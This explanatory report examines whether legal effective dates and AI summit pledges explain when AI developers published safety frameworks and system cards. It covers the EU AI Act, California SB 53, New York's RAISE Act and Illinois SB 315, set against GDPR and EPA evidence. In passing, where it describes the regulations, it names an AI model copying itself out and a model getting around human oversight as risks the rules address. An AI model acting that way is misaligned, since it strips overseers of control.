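# How legal deadlines and effective dates have shaped AI developers' safety and compliance behaviour

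## Which dates bind AI developers, and what does each require?

AI developers, the companies that train large models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, publish documents about the safety of their models. A safety framework sets out how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. A system card reports a single model's capabilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. Companies have also made voluntary commitments, often at international AI summits. These are public promises that no law required at the time.

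Before August 2025, no law in the European Union or the United States required a developer to publish a safety framework or a system card. By December 2026, the EU and California both impose safety duties on the largest developers, and New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027. Many safety documents came out close to a summit or to when a law took effect. To judge whether the date prompted publication, we need to know what each date required and of whom.

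### From signature to fine

A law's text becomes final when a governor signs it or a parliament adopts it, but its duties usually start later, on the effective date. A regulator can investigate and punish breaches from the enforcement date, which may be later still. The time between the effective and enforcement dates is called a grace period. The term also refers to extra time for products that were on sale before the duties began.

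The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). In EU usage, this means the Act became part of the body of law on that date, but its duties begin in stages. Bans on certain uses of AI took effect first, on 2 February 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). Duties for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task, followed on 2 August 2025.

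The grace period comes from an exception in the Act's timetable. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, applies from 2 August 2025, "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines. The powers to investigate providers are in a different chapter, which is not among the provisions that apply early, so they fell under the Act's general date of 2 August 2026.

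For twelve months, a provider could be in breach of the Act while the European Commission had no power to investigate it, order corrections or fine it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). During that year, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, supported implementation, received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to the law firm WSGR in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

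Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models that reached the market before 2 August 2025. The deadline therefore depends on when each model was released. A provider that released one model in July 2025 and another that September had to comply for the September model from the day of release, but has until August 2027 for the July model. Legislators have since postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

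### Which models and companies the laws cover

EU and US state legislators base their main threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, but developers can estimate it before training starts.

The EU sets the lowest compute threshold. Under Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. A stricter tier begins at 10^25 operations and covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that every company with a systemic-risk model on the EU market must meet the Act's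 safety duties unless the AI Office grants it a waiver.

California's compute threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds. Their statutes also count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the compute threshold after its original training run.

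A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would take about twelve days, and would need nearly four months to reach 10^26. A company whose largest model falls between 10^25 and 10^26 has safety duties in the EU but none under California's SB 53. An investor-funded start-up with little revenue that trains a model above 10^26 is a frontier developer under SB 53, but most of the law's duties don't apply to it.

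### What the EU requires, and what a breach can cost

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

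The Act states these duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025, fills them in, and a provider can sign it to show that it meets the Act. Its safety chapter deals with four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Kodama and Chen pick out the more concrete demands:

- Signatories define which attackers their security must stop. At a minimum these include outside attackers who do not work for a state, and insiders, a category that extends to a model copying itself out.
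- They bring in independent external evaluators for a new model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release for evaluation teams.
- They report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen.

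A provider that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show by other adequate means that it does, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such a provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had formal powers to enforce these obligations. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that it can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. WSGR think it is hard to predict how the office will use these powers. The office has said it prefers to try dialogue first, and WSGR note that it may use its formal powers where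 dialogue does not resolve its concerns.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion risks a fine of up to €1.5 billion. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The grounds include breaking a substantive duty, ignoring a request for documents and supplying misleading information, so a provider can be fined for how it responds to an investigation even if it broke no substantive duty.

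### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers had about three months' notice and no grace period, so the Attorney General could sue over violations from the day the duties took effect.

The statute's central document is the "frontier AI framework", which every large frontier developer must write, publish and follow. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the ten topics it has to cover, and the list doubles as a fair description of what a safety framework contains. The developer defines thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk (expert-level help with a biological weapon would be one), and explains how it tests for them. It says what safeguards it applies when a model comes near a threshold, and how it reviews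 those safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. The remaining topics are:

- the role of outside assessors
- the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- the response to safety incidents
- internal governance
- the use of national and international standards
- the occasions for updating the framework
- the risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around human oversight

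The section does not prescribe a title or format, so a developer can adapt its existing safety framework or publish a separate compliance framework to meet the legal duty. The choice affects which of its voluntary promises become enforceable, because a developer that fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework is liable to a penalty.

SB 53 also requires any frontier developer that deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model to publish a transparency report no later than the release. The report must include a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card that includes this information satisfies the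 requirement. System cards often contain much more, which the statute encourages but does not require.

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

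The Attorney General can bring a civil action for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote names only large frontier developers. Even for a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a ceiling of 3% in the EU. Penalties for several violations would add up, but such a company would need about 15 violations at the maximum penalty to reach 3%.

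### New York and Illinois

Both states have enacted their laws, and neither law was yet in effect in early December 2026.

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* in June 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). That version was to take effect ninety days after becoming law, but the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced that with the 2027 date. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

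The final RAISE Act copies much of SB 53, including the ten topics, but requires the framework to describe them "in detail". It also sets a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. Large developers must file a disclosure statement on their ownership and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximums before the amendment as $10 million and $30 million.

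Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* dates Governor JB Pritzker's signature to 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives 7 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules begin to apply, but the framework and audit requirements do not apply until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

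The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other. Payment for the audit may not depend on its findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and judges whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The deadlines for reporting incidents and the maximum penalties match New York's.

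The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws set a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models across the country. If so, developers will in practice follow the strictest state's rule for each duty. A company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little from California's 15-day deadline.

### The calendar

Governments also held AI summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The summits created no legal duties, and the closest they came to setting a deadline was in Seoul, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit.

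| Date | Event | Who is covered | What they must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | No developer, in law | Nothing, in law | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Companies that signed the pledge | Publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit (voluntary) | None |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Companies that signed in Seoul | Due date of the Seoul pledge | None |
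| 2 August 2025 | EU effective date, general-purpose models | Providers of models new to the market from this day; stricter tier from 10^25 operations | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; in the stricter tier also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No fines until 2 August 2026 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 effective date | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
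| February 2026 | India summit | No developer, in law | Nothing, in law | None |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement date | Same providers as in August 2025 | Same duties; also answer the AI Office's requests and give access to models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act effective date | Same tests as SB 53, for models in New York | Detailed framework, transparency reports, disclosure statement, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
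| 1 January 2027 | SB 315 effective date | Same tests as SB 53, for models in Illinois | Disclosure statement, whistleblower protection | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
| 2 August 2027 | End of EU grace period for older models | Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Same duties as for newer models | Same as from August 2026 |
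| 1 January 2028 | SB 315, second stage | Large frontier developers in Illinois | Framework and yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

Some legal deadlines have no fixed calendar date. Under SB 53, a transparency report is due whenever a developer releases a new frontier model. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Since January 2026, therefore, a system card published in a month with no fixed legal deadline may still have been required by law, because the developer's choice of launch date determined when it was due.

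## What would clustering around a deadline prove?

Clustering means that more publications or policy changes fall near a date than their usual rate would produce. It would make coincidence unlikely, but it wouldn't show why the developers acted then. A developer that publishes a safety framework a week before a law takes effect may be complying with the law, but it may also be launching a model that week, responding to a rival or finishing work it planned a year earlier.

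### Six reasons to act near a date

The simplest explanation for clustering is that developers publish because a law requires it. Publishing early gives them no legal advantage, so most documents should appear shortly before the effective date.

A developer may instead want legal certainty. It cannot be sure which measures the EU's AI Office will accept, and signing the Code of Practice reduces that doubt. Developers with this motive should act when the Code opens for signature, and again before the enforcement date, after which a wrong guess can cost them money.

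Developers may also act to make a stricter law less likely. The economic theory comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (working paper 1998, final version 2000). In their model, polluting firms first decide how far to cut emissions voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to organize and lobby for a law. Consumers don't lobby if the voluntary cuts are worth at least as much to them as the law's cuts would be after subtracting the cost of getting it passed.

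Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and would cost them 4 to win. Voluntary cuts worth 6 would leave them nothing to gain by campaigning for it, so firms can prevent the law by doing less than it would have required. If winning the law would cost consumers 10 or more, firms need to do nothing. If it would cost only 1, firms must offer cuts worth 9, and may prefer to let consumers campaign. Voluntary action should therefore grow as a law becomes more likely, and may stop once firms think they cannot prevent it. Firms also find it easier to prevent a law together, because each would otherwise leave the effort to the rest. For AI, the theory predicts joint pledges while a bill is still in draft.

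Reputation and competition can influence companies without any law. Innes and Sam (2008) list further reasons why companies cut pollution voluntarily: to deter boycotts, avoid future liability, attract fewer inspections, and encourage standards that raise their rivals' costs. An AI developer with strong safety practices could likewise gain from strict rules that cost its rivals more. Competition can also weaken commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory lowers its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow, because rivals can undercut them by spending less on safety.

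Finally, a developer may act on its own assessment of risk, for instance because tests show that a new model could help someone build a weapon. The timing then depends on training runs and test results.

| Explanation | When developers should act | What else should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Shortly before the effective date, with little afterwards | Text that follows the statute; little change among developers outside the law; later publication if the date moves back |
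| Heading off stricter rules | While a bill or code is in draft | Joint pledges on the bill's topics, on weaker terms; less effort once the bill passes or fails |
| Legal certainty | When a regulator offers a recognized way to comply, and before the enforcement date | Signatures to the code; wording that follows it closely |
| Reputation | Around summits, scandals and other publicity, whatever the penalty | Prominent announcements; similar action by developers outside the law |
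| Competition | Soon after a rival publishes, launches or loosens a policy | Documents that resemble the rival's; both stricter and looser policies |
| Own assessment of risk | After a worrying test result or incident, on any date | Safeguards that match the test results and go beyond the law |

A developer can have several motives at once. For example, it may base a framework's contents on its own view of the risks but time the release to meet an effective date. Five tests can help tell the explanations apart.

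### Timing against the usual rate

To test whether publications cluster near deadlines, an analyst must first define "near". Suppose the analyst lists six dates in a year, such as effective dates, a summit, the signing of a bill and the start of enforcement, and counts the 30 days on either side of each. Each window is then 61 days long, and six windows that do not overlap cover 366 days, enough to fill a year. Every publication that year would count as near a deadline, including those by developers who did not know about the dates.

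Now suppose the analyst decides in advance to count only documents published on each date or in the 14 days before it. Six 15-day windows cover 90 days, or about 25% of the year. A developer that publishes 12 documents a year at an even rate would publish about three of them in the windows by chance. Four or more would fall there about a third of the time, so four would be weak evidence. Seven or more would fall there only about 1.3% of the time. These probabilities hold only if the documents' dates are independent of each other, so a framework and a system card released together should count as one document.

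The analyst has to fix the window and the list of dates before looking at the publications, because some choice of window will usually produce a cluster. Testing many dates also makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent tests each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is about 40%.

A narrow window misses developers that finish early. With fewer dates, the analyst can use a wider window, because two 31-day windows cover only 17% of the year.

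The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, is an example of a deadline that drew a strong response. The EU adopted it in 2016 and it applied from 25 May 2018, which gave companies two years' notice. Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, monitored the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 member states, a total of 6,759 sites. They scanned the sites twelve times in 2018 and took earlier versions of the privacy policies from the Internet Archive. Half of the websites updated their policies in the month before the law applied, whereas more than 60% had made no change in 2016 or 2017.

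The usual rate is less certain than the burst, because the archive held earlier versions of only some policies. The data before December 2017 came from the archive, and the change of source most likely made policies seem to change significantly between November and December. A tracker of AI policies that starts saving pages shortly before a deadline could produce a similar false jump.

Degeling and colleagues also measured the spread of HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. The share of sites that used it by default rose from 59.9% in December 2017 to 80.2% in November 2018. The average rise was 1.9 percentage points a month, and the rise between early May and June was 3.9 points, so the extra rise near the deadline was about two points. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would credit the law with all 20 points.

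### Match with the legal text

If a duty prompted a document, the document should contain what the duty requires, and earlier versions should not. Degeling and colleagues searched the policies for translated key phrases from the GDPR. The share of policies that mentioned "legitimate interest", one of the law's grounds for using personal data, rose from 7% in January 2018 to 19.2% in May. The share that mentioned a data protection officer rose by nine percentage points, while the share that mentioned consent hardly changed, from 28% to 29.2%. Websites can comply without using the law's vocabulary, so the counts do not measure compliance, but it is hard to see why a term like "legitimate interest" would have spread that spring without the law.

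Length is weaker evidence, because privacy policies were already getting longer. Amos and Mayer (2020), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, collected more than a million policies from over 130,000 websites and found that their length had doubled in twenty years, or about 3.5% a year. The average policy in the GDPR sample grew by 68% between March 2016 and late May 2018, from 2,145 words to 3,603. The two samples differ, but the long-term trend is too slow to explain that much growth.

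For AI, the ten topics in SB 53 can serve as the list of phrases. But safety frameworks already discussed thresholds, safeguards and security before the law existed. A match is therefore informative only if a developer's new framework covers a required topic that its old one left out, or if a separate compliance framework follows the statute's order and wording.

### Stronger response to stronger penalties

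Under the EU's grace period, duties apply from August 2025 but fines only from August 2026. A provider that acts out of legal duty should be ready by the first date, while one that mainly fears fines can wait until the second. This comparison is not possible for the GDPR, because its duties and penalties began on the same day. Summit pledges carry no penalty, so a burst of compliance before the Paris summit would suggest that developers cared about their reputation or hoped to avoid regulation.

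If providers change little in August 2026, that would not prove that fines have no effect. They may have complied in 2025 because they knew the fines were coming, which would leave them little to do a year later.

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory by comparing US states where the threat of regulation was stronger or weaker. They studied releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1987 to 1992, and used per capita membership in two conservation groups as a measure of the threat. Because pollution might affect membership, they replaced actual membership with a prediction based on factors such as education and voting. States with higher predicted membership released less of the chemicals per dollar of industrial output.

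Maxwell and colleagues take this as evidence that companies cut pollution to prevent regulation. But states with more conservationists also have more people who might boycott or embarrass a polluter, so the result also fits the reputation explanation. Some companies may also have been preparing for rules they expected. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, note that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act classified these chemicals as hazardous air pollutants and companies could expect binding standards from 2000.

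Incentives may also affect whether companies sign up more than how they behave. Resources (2007), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, compared voluntary environmental programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Some programmes with larger incentives enrolled nearly every eligible company. Yet participants in the energy programmes cut emissions by less than 10%, and typically by about 5%, even where the incentives were strong. If AI developers behave similarly, a new penalty could lead many of them to sign a code but make only modest changes to their testing or security.

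### Comparison with developers outside the law

Developers whose models or revenue fall below SB 53's thresholds are a natural comparison group. If they publish as many new frameworks in December 2025 as the large developers do, the legal duty alone cannot explain the clustering.

Small developers are an imperfect comparison group because they have fewer staff and may copy the large ones. Studies of the GDPR had a similar problem. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018) compared 6,278 English-language privacy policies from inside and outside the EU, before and after the law. Both sets of policies changed, and the EU policies changed more. But the GDPR also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so many of the companies outside the EU also had to comply.

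Comparison matters most when behaviour was already changing. The clearest warning is the 33/50 Program, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started in February 1991. The agency asked companies to help cut releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies that refused or dropped out faced no penalty. The EPA reported that the 50% cut came a year early.

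GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that about 40% of the reductions between 1988 and 1992 came before the programme started. Companies that never joined made about 26% of all the reductions. Participants did somewhat better, making about 74% of the reductions while producing about 62% of the emissions. But because reductions were measured from 1988, cuts made before the programme began also counted, so companies that had already cut their emissions had a reason to join.

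A treaty on the ozone layer also required companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals. According to Bi and Khanna, these two made up about 14% of releases in 1988, and their releases fell by 86%, while releases of the other chemicals fell by 40%. On those figures, about a quarter of the total reduction came from chemicals that companies had to give up anyway.

An earlier study had credited the programme with lower emissions. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, examined companies from 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited to join the programme, and concluded that the decline in emissions from 1991 to 1995 came from a trend independent of it. As Bi and Khanna explain, the apparent effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for cuts made before the programme and for changes common to all companies in each year.

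Other economists disagree. Bi and Khanna (a different Khanna) followed 12,463 facilities and found that the annual rate of reduction was 35% higher at participating facilities than at others. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) studied 2,034 facilities and found no effect. The studies used different comparison groups. Vidovic and Khanna used only facilities whose parent companies had joined, while Bi and Khanna also included facilities of companies that had stayed out. *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) reports that the published version of the larger study, Bi and Khanna (2012), found an effect for plants but not for whole firms.

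Zhang and Khanna suggest that averages hide opposite responses. In their preferred sample, participants with high emissions emitted 55.3% less than they otherwise would have. Participants with low emissions more than doubled theirs, perhaps because membership protected them from criticism. The increase did not appear in the full sample, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the reduction.

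Even with data on thousands of facilities, economists have not settled whether this pledge worked. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so comparing them can at best reveal a large effect. Voluntary AI pledges raise the same problem of selection. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched their pledges to the US government. Earlier signatories tended to score higher, but they may have signed early because they already did much of what they pledged. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed their behaviour.

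### What happens when a date moves or passes

If legislators postpone a deadline and developers then publish later, the deadline probably mattered. The best evidence would come from a late, unexpected postponement that had nothing to do with the developers. If the developers asked for more time because they were not ready, their slowness may have caused the postponement.

New York's postponement of its RAISE Act is only a limited test of a deadline's effect, because the act overlaps so much with SB 53 that a developer already complying in California had little left to postpone. The act's disclosure statement, which SB 53 does not require, would be a better test.

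If a deadline drives compliance, activity should also slow after it passes. A developer acting on its own view of the risks would have no reason to slow down then. In the GDPR study, the share of websites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6% to 84.5% between January and the end of May 2018, but by only one more percentage point by October. Another 118 sites that had left their policies unchanged since early 2016 updated them in the weeks after the deadline, so an analyst should count late compliance in a separate time window.

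Some effects may outlast a programme. Bi and Khanna report that Innes and Sam found lower releases among 33/50 participants during the programme and from 1996 to 1998, after it had ended. This suggests that the companies had changed how they worked, though an earlier trend could also explain it.

### Model releases and other confounders

A confounder is another event near a deadline that could produce the same pattern. In AI, the most important is the release of a new model. Companies publish a system card with a major model and often revise their policies for it, so a launch in late July can look like a response to the EU's 2 August date.

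*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the timing of changes in AI companies' privacy policies with product releases and regulatory actions. The changes tended to coincide with releases. They often followed regulatory milestones only after a longer lag, and some regulatory events had no visible effect. A company was more likely to change its policy after regulators acted against it specifically. Safety frameworks may not follow the same pattern, but an analyst who ignored product releases could easily attribute a change to the wrong cause.

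The law can also affect when companies release models. The EU gave models already on the market extra time to comply, so providers had a reason to launch in July 2025. If they did, system cards would cluster before the effective date because providers wanted to postpone their duties.

Analysts can reduce the problem by counting system cards per model release instead of per month. If every major release had a system card before the law and still has one afterwards, the law has not changed how often developers publish one with a release, even if many cards appear near the date. Frameworks need a separate count, because a developer can revise one without releasing a model. A revision is easiest to attribute to a deadline when it comes in a month with no launch, no summit and no new policy from a rival.

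## Did summit deadlines produce safety frameworks?

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which gave them until 10 February 2025. The pledge shows how developers respond to a public deadline when there is no penalty for missing it.

### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the signatories included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the best-known American developers.

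The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text. Each company's framework had to cover severe risks, and in particular to:

- set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, with examples and the reasons for choosing them
- explain how the company would keep risks below the thresholds, including how it would secure unreleased model weights
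- describe what the company would do if a model reached a threshold
- commit the company not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds

The text names no body to check the frameworks and has no procedure for a company that misses the date. A company could change its approach later if it published its reasons.

Some signatories had already done much of the work of writing a framework. In the announcement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju pointed to the Preparedness Framework the company had adopted the year before. Others had yet to write one. Inflection AI co-founder Reid Hoffman looked forward to discussing "our safety framework alongside other companies" at the French summit, but Inflection appears on neither of the main 2025 lists of published frameworks.

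### Who published, and when

Both lists come from METR, a non-profit that researches the risks of advanced AI models. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names twelve companies with frameworks, ten of which had signed the pledge in Seoul. A footnote also lists IBM and Samsung as having published similar documents in response to the pledge.

METR does not give publication dates, but several of the documents include a date in their text or file name. Amazon's file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests edits on 7 and 9 February. The web address of G42's file contains what looks like a timestamp for 6 February. Cohere's and Microsoft's documents give only the month.

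| Seoul signatory | Document | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | About 6 February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | By August 2024 |
| IBM | Similar document | By March 2025 |
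| Inflection AI | None | None |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None | None |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2023 |
| Samsung Electronics | Similar document | By March 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | None |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft dated 20 February 2025 |
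| Zhipu.ai | None | None |

Three new frameworks probably came out in the ten days ending 10 February. Meta (2025) published on the 3rd, G42 around the 6th and Amazon around the 9th. The count rises to five if Cohere and Microsoft published before the summit opened. It excludes Naver's framework, which is undated in METR's list, and Google DeepMind's announcement of 4 February (reproduced by DevX), which updated an existing framework.

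### Comparison with an even spread

The Seoul announcement came 265 days before 10 February 2025. If all 16 signatories had published a new framework at an even rate over that time, about 0.6 frameworks would have been expected in any ten-day window, and the chance of three or more would have been about 2%. Only about seven signatories on METR's list published their first framework after the pledge, which lowers the expected number to about 0.26. A 30-day window would raise that number to about 0.8, still well below three.

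Frameworks take time to write, so an even spread is unrealistic. If no company could have finished before November 2024, seven frameworks spread evenly over the remaining 100 days or so would average 0.7 per ten-day window. The burst is still larger than that, but it consists of very few documents, and only Meta's has an exact date. The companies also watch one another, so their dates are not independent.

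A count of companies by year shows the same pattern without relying on exact dates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. If it was 12, at most five companies had one at the start of the year, and at least seven published their first during it. METR had already counted 12 in March, so the whole increase came in about three months.

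The summit explains the burst better than any other event that month. The EU's first bans also took effect within the ten-day window, but they did not require a framework. Google DeepMind announced its revision the day after Meta published. It seems more likely that both companies were preparing for the summit than that Google DeepMind was responding to Meta, since a long policy document is hard to revise overnight.

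Dates alone cannot show whether these companies would have written frameworks without the pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs before it existed. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) provides direct evidence of the pledge's influence, because it traces its origin to the Seoul commitments. METR's footnote also links IBM's and Samsung's documents to the pledge.

All twelve companies on METR's March list had signed the pledge by the time of the Paris summit. This fits the idea that signing led companies to publish frameworks, but companies that already planned one may also have been more willing to sign.

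### Late signatures

The UK government added more companies to its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the pledge was due. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

Three days is too short to write a serious framework, so a company that signed then either had one nearly ready, had another reason to sign, such as the publicity around the summit, or both. Nvidia and Magic were on METR's list by March, while MiniMax and 01.ai did not appear there or in the December edition. They risked little by signing late, since nobody checked at signing whether a company had a framework.

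### Whether the frameworks kept the promise

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, published grades for the signatories nine days after the deadline. It checked whether each company had publicly met every component of the pledge, a stricter test than whether the company had published something. Ten of the 16 had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The reviewers found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

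The letter grades reflect the reviewers' opinion of how good each policy was and, where they had evidence, how the company applied it. The count of ten is easier to check against another source, because METR recorded which common elements each framework contained. Three of those elements closely match the Seoul text:

| Element | Original signatories that had it in March 2025 | Signatories with frameworks that lacked it |
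|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 8 of 16 | Cohere, Naver |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 of 16 | Cohere, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 6 of 16 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. The Midas Project also found that six companies had met every component, but it did not count Meta among them. Both reviews suggest that well under half of the signatories did what they had promised.

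Cohere published its framework by the deadline, but the document had none of the three elements. METR notes that it deals with risks to Cohere's business customers, such as malware and insecure code, whereas the pledge concerned severe risks.

Other companies attached conditions that the pledge did not contain. Meta promised to protect its models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Google warned that it might not adopt its own measures unless other companies adopted similar ones, which fits the competition explanation.

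The summit put little pressure on companies that had not met their commitments. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* merely "notes" the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. Any damage to a company's reputation had to come from outside groups. Jimmy Pham, a programme manager at The Midas Project, called on governments and civil society to stop companies profiting from promises they did not keep.

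### What happened after the date had passed

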